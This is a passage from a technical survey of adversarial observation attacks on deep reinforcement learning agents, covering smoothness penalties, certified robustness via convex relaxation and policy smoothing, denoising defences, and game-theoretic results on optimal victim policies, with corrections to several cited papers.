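Zhang and colleagues integrate the absolute difference between the densities without halving it, although their proof of Theorem 5 uses the halved definition. Their expression therefore approaches 2 for distant actions, but a total variation distance is at most 1. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* independently derives the correct formula for noise added to observations.

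A value-loss bound that uses both printed formulas is still valid despite this error, because this distance is too large by a factor of two, while the constant in Theorem 5 is too small by at most a quarter. The factor of two makes no difference in a training penalty, because the penalty's weight can be rescaled to offset it.

The exact formula also covers Gaussian policies, with $m$ in place of $d/\sigma$. For $m=1$ the distance is 0.38, while Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.5. For $m>2$, Pinsker's bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

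Any guarantee obtained this way holds for the noisy policy, not the original one. A developer can train without the noise and add it at deployment, but more noise makes the actions less precise.

### Policies that pick the highest-valued action

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of every action and takes the one with the highest estimate. As with any deterministic policy with finitely many actions, the total variation distance between its action distributions at two observations is either 0 or 1, so it cannot be reduced gradually. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the margin by which the top action's estimate exceeds the next best. If the top action at $s$ keeps a positive margin at every observation in $B(s)$, the attacker cannot change the victim's action in that state.

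### The largest shift within the perturbation set

Finding the worst observation in $B(s)$ is a maximisation problem. Plain gradient ascent never leaves the true state, because the squared distance between $\mu(\hat s)$ and $\mu(s)$ is at its minimum there. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to every step, the same noise that the programming error described earlier nearly removed:

$$\hat s_{k+1}=\mathrm{proj}_{B(s)}\Big(\hat s_k+\eta\,\nabla D(\hat s_k)+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi_k\Big),$$

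where $D$ is the quantity to maximise, $\eta$ the step size, $\xi_k$ standard normal noise and $\beta$ a setting that makes the noise weaker as it grows. Ten steps were enough for their PPO agents. A DQN's margin is not normally at an extreme at the true state, so an ordinary gradient search works there.

The attacker is allowed to show any observation the search finds, so the action shift that observation causes is a lower bound on the maximum shift. The bound may be loose because the search can stop at a local maximum.

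Convex relaxation gives an upper bound on the action shift. A network alternates between linear steps, which are easy to bound, and nonlinear functions such as $\max(0,z)$. The method replaces the graph of each nonlinear function with a convex region that contains it, then bounds the network's output over these regions. Because the relaxation includes every output the real network can produce, the bound is never below the true maximum.

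Take a network that computes $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$ for an input $x$ between $-1$ and 1. Its output is $|x|$, so the true maximum is 1. The cheapest relaxation, interval bound propagation, keeps only the range of each intermediate number. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so it gives a bound of 2, because it loses the information that the two terms cannot be large together. A linear relaxation uses the fact that $\max(0,z)\le(z+1)/2$ on this range. The bounds on the two terms then add up to

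$$\frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{-x+1}{2}=1,$$

which is exact. In deeper networks the linear version also leaves a gap, but usually a much smaller one. Zhang and colleagues found interval propagation alone too loose for stable training and combined it with a linear method that takes a few times as long as running the network. Training an Atari agent took about 15 hours normally, 40 with gradient search and 50 with relaxation.

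### The smoothness penalty

The penalty adds up the largest shift at each state the agent has visited. For PPO it is

$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big),$$

and training minimises the usual loss plus this sum times a fixed weight. Theorem 5 has a maximum over all states where the penalty has a sum over visited ones, which is easier to optimise. For DDPG, the distance between the two actions replaces the quadratic form. For DQN, with $a^*$ the top action at the true state, the penalty is

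$$\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}.$$

This penalty falls until $a^*$ scores at least $c$ higher than every other action at every allowed observation, and then stays constant. The perturbation budget starts at zero and grows during training, which gives the agent time to learn the task.

The largest gain in 2020 was on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot with 376 readings. Zhang and colleagues used five attacks: random noise, a gradient attack on the agent's value estimates, a search for the largest change in action, robust Sarsa, and a combination of the last two. The combination did the most damage in all three cases below.

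| Humanoid, $\varepsilon=0.075$ | No attack | Lowest of five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5271 | 884 |
| Penalty with noisy gradient search | 6624 | 6074 |
| Penalty with convex relaxation | 6401 | 4690 |

The unattacked score also rose, and at least 15 training runs per method confirmed this. But none of the five attacks solves the attack MDP by reinforcement learning, so the true worst-case score is probably lower than 6074. The ordinary agent's score also fell below 884, to 716, under a variant of the Sarsa attack in the paper's appendix.

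In Pong, a ten-step gradient attack with a budget of $1/255$ per pixel lowered an ordinary DQN's score from 21 to $-21$. Agents trained with the penalty still scored 21.

### What an action certificate guarantees

An action is certified if convex relaxation proves that no observation in $B(s)$ lets another action overtake it. The attack that produced the scores no longer matters for such an action. Zhang and colleagues report the share of certified actions for two versions of the DQN penalty:

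| Game | Gradient search: no attack / attacked | Certified | Relaxation: no attack / attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / 21 | 0% | 21 / 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 23.7 | 0% | 30 / 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1245 / 1006 | 0% | 1235 / 1232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 / 20,402 | 0% | 44,638 / 44,732 | 47.5% |

Both Pong agents have perfect scores, but we know only that this particular attack failed against the first. The second has a certificate that no attack within the budget could have changed any of its actions in the 50 test episodes. The certificate also covers the score, because the same action leads to the same next true state, given the same random events, and this holds at every step of the episode. It applies only to the starting conditions of those episodes.

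One uncertified action breaks this chain. If $n$ frames lack a certificate and $m$ actions are possible in each, there are $m^n$ sequences of actions to check (the paper has $n^m$ by mistake). Twenty frames with two possible actions each give more than a million sequences, and the states along every new sequence need their own certificates.

With continuous actions, a certificate can only limit how far the action moves. For DDPG on Hopper, where each of three action components runs from $-1$ to 1, the penalty reduced the average certified distance from 2.61 to 0.050. This is a large improvement in smoothness, but it guarantees almost nothing about reward, because for $\gamma=0.99$ the averaged bound on lost value is informative only when the average action shift is below 0.01. With noise of $\sigma=0.1$, a distance of 0.050 corresponds to a shift of 0.20. Reducing the shift to 0.01 at the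 same distance would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2, the full width of the action range.

The certificates for PPO are no better in this respect. The penalty lowered the certified divergence on Hopper from 32 to 0.12, which still allows a shift of 0.20, and on Humanoid from 925,140 to 3.5, which allows a shift of 0.82. The relaxation-trained Humanoid agent kept almost three quarters of its score in the tests, but its certificate does not rule out an attacker changing most of its actions.

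### Adjusting the weight during training

The weight of the penalty matters a great deal. Too small a weight leaves the agent fragile, and too large a weight makes it ignore its task. The usual approach is to try several values and keep the best one fixed throughout training. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam and colleagues let the training process set it. They maximise the ordinary return $J(\pi)$ subject to a limit on the loss under attack,

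$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\le\eta\,|J(\pi_k)|,$$

where $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$ is the return under the optimal attack, $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\eta$ is the tolerated fraction, for instance 20%. The loss itself is unknown, so they replace it with an upper bound $C(\pi)$, such as the corrected constant times the average action shift. After each batch of experience they update the weight $\lambda$:

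$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda+\nu\,\big(C(\pi)-\eta|J(\pi_k)|\big)\big\},$$

where $\nu$ is a step size. The weight rises while the bound exceeds the tolerance and falls otherwise. One variant uses the bound with nominal advantages. Another drops the tolerance and requires that the worst-case value not fall from one policy to the next.

They tested the agents against 2,328 learned attackers each, as they did for Advis. In the table, the first number is the score without an attack and the second is the lowest under attack:

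| Penalty | Weight | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action shift | fixed | 4903 / 3796 | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 |
| Action shift | adjusted | 4983 / 4802 | 2276 / 1074 | 5763 / 3866 |
| With nominal advantages | fixed | 5272 / 4614 | 2877 / 1054 | 4588 / 3977 |
| With nominal advantages | adjusted | 5903 / 3728 | 2617 / 1487 | 5585 / 4644 |
| With worst-case advantages | fixed | 4786 / 4397 | 3147 / 1151 | 4800 / 4444 |
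| With worst-case advantages | adjusted | 5335 / 4670 | 2782 / 1157 | 4434 / 1603 |

Adjusting the weight raised the lowest score in six of the nine comparisons, once by only six points. The largest gain was with the plain penalty on Walker2d, where the lowest score rose from 401 to 3866, but the last variant lost almost as much on the same robot. Training took about 2.5 hours instead of 2.2 for the plain penalty.

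These scores somewhat overstate how well all the methods perform. Andam and colleagues ran the full test on several agents per method and reported the best one, whereas the 2021 results are for a median agent. Each score is also an average over the middle half of the episodes, which leaves out the worst quarter.

The tolerance is not a guarantee either. Both tolerance-based Walker2d agents were trained with $\eta=10\%$, but their scores fell by 33% and 17% under attack. This comparison is rough because the tolerance applies to discounted return and the scores are undiscounted. For $\gamma=0.99$, the bound on the plain penalty would meet a 10% tolerance only if the average action shift were 0.0005 or less, which is 1/400 of the shift certified on Hopper. In practice, the method omits the terms for the change between successive policies, estimates the largest reward from recorded episodes,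 and rescales the gradients so that the constraint does not outweigh the task objective.

Developers also still have to choose the tolerance. Under robust Sarsa, the variant with nominal advantages scored 888 on HalfCheetah with a tolerance of 10% and 4680 with 20%. The plain penalty scored 4858 on Walker2d with 10% and 1679 with 50%.

### Certificates on the whole return

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues considered it infeasible to certify a return for most tasks, because the environment is too complex to analyse. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids this analysis by using randomised smoothing. It adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation before the policy receives it, and treats everything after that as a black box. The attacker's budget $B$ limits the Euclidean norm of all the alterations in an episode taken together.

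Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the noisy agent's total reward is at most $x$ when there is no attack. Under any attack within the budget, this probability is at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(F(x))+B/\sigma\big).$$

Suppose the agent reaches its goal in 90% of unattacked episodes. An attacker with $B=\sigma$ cannot reduce this success rate below 61%, and one with $B=2\sigma$ cannot reduce it below 24%. The developer estimates $F$ by running the agent many times, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

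Treating the episode as a whole gives a much tighter bound than adding up the steps. If each alteration shifts the distribution of one noisy observation by a total variation distance of 0.001, then over 1,000 steps the coupling argument gives an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability that the attacked and unattacked agents diverge. But the Euclidean budget grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the distance between the distributions of whole episodes is about 0.03.

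Even so, the usual test budgets are far too large for these certificates. An attacker who can change each of Hopper's 11 readings by up to 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps has a total budget of $0.075\sqrt{11{,}000}\approx 7.9$. The readings have a typical spread of about 1 after normalisation, so noise large enough to match this budget would obscure them.

*CROP* (2021) also smooths policies with noise. It gives lower bounds on the expected return and on a chosen percentile of the return, such as the median. Another of its methods smooths each state individually and searches through the action changes an attacker could cause, which gives an absolute lower bound on the return where the search is feasible. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) certifies the expected return for the Euclidean budget and for a budget on the summed absolute changes. Its bounds were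 higher than those of an earlier method at large budgets, most clearly in Freeway, but the advantage shrank as the noise increased. Too much noise also lowered the reward.

An expected return can hide rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* therefore bounds the exponential utility of the return $G$ of a smoothed policy,

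$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big],\qquad \beta<0,$$

where $\beta$ now measures risk aversion. If $G$ is 10 or 0 with equal probability, the mean is 5 but the utility for $\beta=-0.1$ is only 3.8. The method considers every distribution of episodes within a certain divergence of the unattacked one. This set contains all those the attacker can produce and more, so the minimum over it is a valid lower bound, and finding it is a convex problem with two unknowns. A margin for sampling error makes the bound hold with a probability of at least 99%.

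The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation, because an early change affects everything after it. That reason alone does not rule out a worse attack spread over later steps. The 2021 paper on policy smoothing supports the assumption better by proving that using the whole Euclidean budget on the first observation is the worst case for its own bound.

Agents trained to be moderately risk-averse generally had higher certified bounds than risk-neutral ones in a lunar landing game, a pole-balancing task and a machine maintenance problem, especially for large budgets. In the maintenance problem, a cautious agent repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so a misread wear level changes its decision less often. An overly cautious agent repairs so early that the cost outweighs the benefit. In the landing game, the bounds at large budgets may be higher simply because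 risk-averse training improves the agent's worst episodes, which mainly determine the bound at those budgets. The noise in that game has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a budget of 0.2 on the summed changes already allows a total variation distance of 0.95.

### Policies behind a denoiser

A developer can also leave the policy alone and clean up what it sees. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, train one network to detect suspicious observations and another to reconstruct the true ones. They apply the smoothness penalty to the denoiser's weights instead of the policy's. They also prove that the lost value is at most proportional to the largest reconstruction error. With the corrected constants, and a Gaussian policy with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each action component, their bound becomes

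$$V_\pi(s_0)-V_{\text{attacked}}(s_0)\le\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{L}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\mathrm{den}(\hat s)-s\|_2.$$

Here $\mathrm{den}(\hat s)$ is the cleaned observation and $L$ is the policy's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the mean action per unit change in the observation. Xiong and colleagues' constant depends on the policy, although they describe it as independent, because it contains $L$, which can be very large for a neural network.

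The bound requires the largest error over all allowed observations, but the measured errors are only averages, between 0.022 and 0.057 per reading under an attack that seeks the largest change in action. The bound also assumes that the denoiser is always on. In the actual system, an altered observation that the detector misses goes straight to the policy.

The defended agents kept 91% to 100% of their unattacked score. Under four kinds of attack that ignored the defence, the defended PPO agents' lowest scores ranged from 1042 on Ant to 3765 on HalfCheetah. Xiong and colleagues then adapted the attacks to also target the detector and denoiser, and the changes in score ranged from a 28% fall to a 63% rise. An attacker who knows about the defence can always repeat the old attack, so an optimal adapted attack would never raise the victim's score. The rises therefore suggest the adapted attacks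 were well short of optimal.

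## Choosing a policy when the attacker responds to it

A developer who expects an attack would like the policy with the highest worst-case value, the $\pi$ that attains

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s).$$

For any given policy, the inner minimum is the attack MDP. The outer maximum is a harder kind of problem because the victim does not see the true state. An attacker of a fixed policy always has a deterministic attack that is optimal from every state, but Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the victim does not always have a policy with both properties.

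### No memoryless policy is best from every state

Their proof uses the three-state environment in which $A_1$ stays in place, $A_2$ moves on around the cycle, and the attacker may show any state as any other. $A_2$ is the right action in $S_1$, and $A_1$ is right in $S_2$ and $S_3$. With a discount factor of 0.99, some memoryless policies have these worst-case values:

| Policy | from $S_1$ | from $S_2$ | from $S_3$ |
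|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, uses both actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always $A_1$ | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always $A_2$ | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| $A_1$ with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $A_1$ with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Six of the eight deterministic policies use both actions, so the attacker can trigger either action in any state, and always triggers the wrong one. The other two ignore the observation, and the better of them earns only 33.7 from $S_1$. Choosing actions by coin toss earns 50 from $S_1$, so no deterministic policy does as well as the coin toss from every state. The paper's proof describes all eight as no better than the coin toss. That is true from $S_1$, but always choosing $A_1$ earns twice as much as the coin toss from $S_2$ and $S_3$.

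Even among random policies, none is best from every starting state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$, because always choosing $A_1$ earns that much. This requires a reward at every step. Since the attacker can show any observation in those states, the policy would have to choose $A_1$ with certainty at every observation. But then it would never leave $S_1$, and would earn 0 from there.

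Another random policy does better than the coin. If the action probabilities vary with the observation, the attacker can still show the same observation at every step, so the policy does no better than one that always uses the probabilities for that observation. For any given starting state, the best memoryless policy therefore uses the same action probabilities for every observation, and only its probability of choosing $A_1$ remains to be set. Starting from $S_1$, the value is highest, at 60.7, when this probability is about 0.9. A higher probability keeps the victim longer in $S_2$ and $S_3$, where staying is rewarded, but also delays the escape from $S_1$.

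### Undoing a known attack

Suppose now that the attacker's rule $\nu$ is fixed and the victim knows it. By Lemma 2 of the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the victim then faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which $\nu(\hat s|s)$ is the probability of observation $\hat s$ in state $s$. Memory is useful in such a process. The victim can keep a belief $b$, a probability for each true state, and update it after taking action $a$ and seeing $\hat s$:

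$$b'(s')\ \propto\ \nu(\hat s|s')\sum_s b(s)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

The sum gives the victim's prediction of its state after its last action. The factor in front measures how well each candidate state explains the observation the attacker has shown, so even a false observation can carry information.

A victim without memory can sometimes undo an attack. In the three-state environment, the attack that reduces the ordinary optimal policy's value to 0 shows $S_1$ as $S_2$ and the other two states as $S_1$. A victim that knows this can earn 100 from every state by choosing $A_2$ when it sees $S_2$ and $A_1$ when it sees $S_1$. But once the attacker learns the new policy, it can bring the value back to 0 by showing $S_1$ and $S_2$ truthfully and $S_3$ as $S_2$.

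Memory lets the agent resist the attack in the grid world of the 2021 paper, where one-square shifts of its observed position keep sending it into a trap. Zhang and colleagues gave the resulting partially observable process to a solver called SARSOP, which produced a finite-state controller with eight memory nodes. The controller almost eliminated the effect of the attack and earned close to the full reward.

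They tested the controller only against the attack it was computed for. An attacker who knows the controller can also solve the attack MDP for it, which has eight times as many states, one for each pair of square and node. McMahan and colleagues warn that defending against one particular attack leads to a cycle in which each side keeps adapting to the other, and that an attacker could even lie about its method to trick the victim into choosing a bad policy. They therefore want the victim to choose its policy assuming that the attacker will respond as harmfully as it can.

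### Randomised attacks

Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, start from the observation that a victim who knows a deterministic attack may be able to reverse it. Reversal is possible only if the attack preserves the distinctions that matter. For example, nobody can recover the true state from a deterministic attack that shows $S_1$ in every state. When an attack is reversible, the attacker can protect it by randomising.

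Their attack takes place during training. The environment has one of several possible sets of transition probabilities, $X$, and the victim knows how likely each one is beforehand. The attacker draws a false set $Y$ at random, with probabilities that may depend on $X$, and makes the victim learn $Y$. The victim knows these probabilities but not the result of the draw. Let $P_e$ be the probability that the best possible guess of $X$ from $Y$ is wrong. If each $X$ has its own optimal policy, and using any other policy costs at least $c$, then the victim's expected loss $R$ satisfies

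$$R\ge c\,P_e,\qquad H(P_e)+P_e\log|\Omega|\ \ge\ H(X)-I(X;Y).$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of possibilities, $H$ measures uncertainty, and $I(X;Y)$ is the information that $Y$ gives about $X$. The less information gets through, the more often the victim must guess wrong, whatever defence it uses. The attacker minimises $I(X;Y)$ subject to a limit on the average distortion its deception introduces. This is the rate-distortion problem in information theory.

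In an example with three states, three actions and two equally likely sets of transition probabilities, the attacker makes $Y$ independent of $X$. The victim then has to use a compromise policy and loses 3.84, or 44.3% of the value it could have had.

The attacker can do this through observations alone, by drawing a random permutation of the states before training and using it to relabel every observation. But Lu and colleagues leave the rewards in the victim's data unaltered, so if rewards differ between states, a victim could use them to work out some or all of the permutation. The attack also differs from one in an SA-MDP because it ignores perturbation sets and keeps the same relabelling throughout training. The role of chance still carries over to SA-MDPs, where randomising gains an attacker nothing against a fixed policy but can matter a great deal once the victim adapts.

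Lu and colleagues also found that a victim who is unsure of the transition probabilities may have no policy that is best from every state, even without an attacker. Their example has two states and two actions. One action stays in the current state and the other switches, but the victim does not know which is which and cannot learn it. The largest reward comes from staying in the second state. With their rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, choosing different actions in the two states is worth 4.65 from the first state and 5.17 from the second, while choosing the same action in both is worth 1.41 and 5.89. The conflict between starting states thus comes from missing information, which can have causes other than an attacker.

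### Memory against an attacker who responds

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues suggested history-dependent policies as a possible way out. Kaplowitz and colleagues proved in September 2026 that memory does not restore a policy that is best from every state. Their counterexample is again the three-state environment:

1. A policy that is best from every state must earn 100 from $S_3$, as always choosing $A_1$ does, and at least 50 from $S_1$, as the coin does.
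2. Start the victim in $S_1$ and let the attacker tell the truth. To earn anything, the victim must at some point choose $A_2$ with positive probability. Say this first happens when it has seen $S_1$ for the $n$th time.
3. Now start the victim in $S_3$ and let the attacker show $S_1$ for the first $n$ steps. The victim cannot tell the difference, so it stays in $S_3$ until step $n$ and then leaves with positive probability.
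4. Leaving $S_3$ forgoes a reward, so the value from $S_3$ is below 100, which contradicts the first step.

Memory is still worth a lot here if the victim knows something about where it starts. Three plans that count steps and ignore all observations have the following values, which no attacker can change:

| Plan | from $S_1$ | from $S_2$ | from $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $A_1$ | 0 | 100 | 100 |
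| $A_2$ once, then always $A_1$ | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| $A_2$ twice, then always $A_1$ | 99.01 | 0 | 99 |

A victim that knows it starts in $S_1$ can earn the full 100 by moving once and then staying, compared with 60.7 for the best memoryless policy. If it is equally likely to start in $S_1$ or $S_3$, moving twice always leaves it in $S_2$ or $S_3$ and earns 99 on average, compared with about 62 for the best memoryless policy. No policy that relies on observations can beat the best plan that ignores them, because the attacker may show the same observation forever.

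Kaplowitz and colleagues assume that the victim does not see its rewards. If it did, it could choose $A_1$ first and switch to $A_2$ after a reward of zero, which only happens in $S_1$. This policy earns 99, 100 and 100. No policy would be best from every state even then, because the victim has to choose its first action before seeing any reward, but it would lose at most 1 from the conflict.

The natural remedy is to fix the probabilities of the starting states and ask for the highest worst-case value on average over them. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that this problem always has a solution if both sides may randomise and use their full history. The solution is one half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies $(\pi^*,\nu^*)$ in which neither side gains by changing its policy alone:

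$$V(\pi,\nu^*)\ \le\ V(\pi^*,\nu^*)\ \le\ V(\pi^*,\nu)\qquad\text{for all }\pi\text{ and }\nu.$$

A game of $N$ steps has an equilibrium by von Neumann's minimax theorem, because each side has finitely many complete plans. The discounted rewards after step $N$ total at most $\gamma^N R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, which goes to zero as $N$ grows, so a limiting argument gives an equilibrium of the infinite game. In equilibrium it doesn't matter which side commits to its policy first.

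### Solving the game

To compute an equilibrium, Kaplowitz and colleagues adapt a solver by Karel Horák and colleagues for games in which one player sees the state and the other does not. The solver requires simultaneous moves, whereas in an SA-MDP the victim moves after the attacker. They therefore use the game described earlier, which splits each step into a half for the attacker and a half for the victim, each discounted by $\sqrt\gamma$. The idle player's dummy moves are forced, so neither player can use them to send signals. Every pair of policies has the same value in this game as in the SA-MDP, and an equilibrium of one translates directly into an equilibrium of the other.

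The solver treats the value of the game as a function of the belief over true states. For a fixed victim policy, the worst-case value is linear in the starting probabilities, because the attacker sees the starting state and can respond to each separately. The best value over all policies is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex, and the solver can bound it above and below using finitely many beliefs. The solver repeatedly follows the branch of the game where the gap between the bounds matters most and tightens them there. It stops when the gap at the starting belief is small enough and returns a policy for each side.

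Kaplowitz and colleagues checked the method on a game with two decisions that they could solve by hand. The victim first chooses $A$, which leads to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with equal probability, or $B$, which leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$. The attacker then either tells the truth or shows $s_1$ as $s_2$, $s_2$ as $s_3$, or $s_3$ as $s_1$. The second choice determines the payoff:

| True state | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
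|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| $s_2$ | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| $s_3$ | −2 | −2 | 0 |

An attacker with memory shows $s_3$ whenever the victim began with $A$, and $s_2$ whenever it began with $B$. The victim learns nothing from the observation, and its best second choice is $B$, which gives a reward of 2 or −2 with equal probability, so the value is 0. A memoryless attacker cannot do this, because it would have to show $s_2$ as $s_3$ after $A$ and truthfully after $B$. Kaplowitz and colleagues give a value of 0.25 when both sides are memoryless, and conclude that the victim is worse off against an attacker with memory, even when the victim also has memory.

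That conclusion holds only if the memoryless attacker must commit first. In the proposed memoryless solution, the victim begins with $A$ and then answers $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ with $A$, $B$ and $C$. An attacker who knows this can show $s_2$ as $s_3$ and $s_3$ as $s_1$, which lowers the return from 0.25 to −1.5, so the proposed policy and attack are not an equilibrium. A memoryless victim can guarantee at most 0, the same as a victim with memory. In general, memory cannot lower the victim's best guarantee when the attacker responds to its policy, because memory gives the victim more policies to choose from, and an attacker with memory does no more harm to a memoryless victim than one without.

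In the Atari game Freeway, giving both sides memory recovered more than half of the value that the victim lost to the attack. The test covered 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames. From the game's usual starting position, a fixed sequence of actions was optimal, so no attack on the observations could do any harm. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore made the victim start with equal probability in one of two positions that the attacker could make look like each other. The victim's value was 0.857 without an attack, 0.817 under attack when both sides had memory, and about 0.759 under attack when neither did.

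The solver took 2 seconds on Freeway, because many histories in the game amount to the same situation. For randomly generated games with four actions, the solving time rose from 1.5 seconds for 6 steps to 52 seconds for 8 and 37 minutes for 10, where the game had 3.1 million states. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game, so exact solutions will remain limited to short games.

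### Why defending is harder than attacking

The exponential growth is not just a weakness of this solver. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard. Their proof uses an attacker with no choices at all. Take any partially observable process in which each state $s$ always produces the same observation $o(s)$, and let the perturbation set be

$$B(s)=\{o(s)\}.$$

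The attacker can only show $o(s)$, so choosing the best defence is the same problem as solving the original process. Earlier work had shown that such processes are hard to solve. The theorem that McMahan and colleagues cite for approximate solutions covers deterministic memoryless policies, while the one they cite for random memoryless policies covers only exact solutions.

Finding the best attack on a given policy in the same SA-MDP takes only polynomial time, because the attacker can pick an observation for each state separately. The victim has to pick one set of action probabilities for each observation, and these apply in every state where the attacker may show that observation. In the three-state environment, a victim that sees $S_1$ may be in any of the three states. The victim therefore can't choose its action probabilities for each state separately, just as an attacker who isn't allowed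 to show the same observation twice can't choose its observations separately.

Defence becomes easy again if the attacker cannot falsify observations. An attacker who replaces the victim's actions, for example, leaves the victim with a clear view of the state. McMahan and colleagues show that the victim can then plan backwards from the last step $H$:

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\min_{a'\in B(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a')+\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a')V_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

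The attacker and the victim both see everything they need, so a deterministic policy is enough and can be computed in polynomial time. In the paper's lava grid, the defended victim walks between the two corner regions open to attack and still earns the full return of 3, because a safe route of the same length happens to exist.

### If the optimal action never changes

These negative results concern the worst cases, and realistic tasks could be easier. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the consistency assumption that every observation the attacker may show has the same optimal actions as the true state. The ordinary optimal policy then loses no reward under attack, and since no policy can get more reward, it is also the most robust one.

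To support this assumption, Li and colleagues show examples in which a gradient attack changes a trained network's action while the best action stays the same. They also prove that, if the optimal action values are continuous almost everywhere, the assumption can fail only within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ of a state where two actions tie for best or where the action values jump. They estimate the volume of these exceptions at around $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state space. This volume would be negligible if the states were images.

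This estimate is too optimistic for most tasks. If one action is best in one region and another is best in a neighbouring region, a boundary of ties or jumps must separate them. In a plane, this boundary is a line, and the states within $\varepsilon$ of it form a strip whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, not $\varepsilon^2$. The same holds in higher dimensions. Volume is also a poor measure of how often the exceptions matter, since an agent that balances a pole spends most of its time near the boundary between pushing left and pushing right.

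Taken literally, the assumption is even stronger. If no step of length $\varepsilon$ changes the optimal action, no chain of such steps does either, so in a connected state space a single action would have to be optimal everywhere. The assumption can hold in an interesting task only if states with different optimal actions are always more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Game screens may satisfy this, because moving a ball by one pixel changes some brightness values by far more than $1/255$, but a car's position does not, because it varies continuously.

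In the 2025 follow-up, Li, Zhang and colleagues impose the assumption on the attacker by limiting perturbations to the smaller set $B^*(s)$ described earlier. They call the resulting model an intrinsic SA-MDP, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within that set.

A better argument for their position is that mistakes near a tie are cheap. Suppose that no optimal action value changes by more than $\eta$ between the true state $s$ and an allowed observation $\hat s$. If $a$ is optimal at $s$ and $a'$ is optimal at $\hat s$, then

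$$Q^*(s,a')\ \ge\ Q^*(\hat s,a')-\eta\ \ge\ Q^*(\hat s,a)-\eta\ \ge\ Q^*(s,a)-2\eta.$$

One mistake reduces the victim's return by at most $2\eta$, so even a victim that errs at every step loses at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$. This guarantee can be useful when the task is smooth and the budget is small, and it requires no assumption about consistency.

The three-state environment shows how such small losses add up. Without an attack, the right action is worth 100 in every state and the wrong one 99, so a single mistake loses only 1. But the attacker can cause the same mistake at every step, and the discounted losses then total 100, which is the entire value.

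Li and colleagues also explain why trained agents are fragile even in tasks where the optimal policy is robust. Training usually makes the *average* error of the action values small, but the errors can still be large in tiny patches of states. Suppose the states run from 0 to 1 and the attacker's budget is 0.01. Fifty evenly spaced patches, each 0.00001 wide, cover only 0.05% of the states, yet every state has one within reach. An agent that errs only in these patches plays almost perfectly without an attack, but an attacker can make it err in any state. Li and colleagues therefore train a network to keep the *largest* error small, which rules out such patches. In the one-dimensional example of their theorem, this still leaves a vulnerable strip of width about $2\varepsilon$ around the point where the best action changes. More accurate training cannot remove the strip because the exact optimal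 policy has it too.
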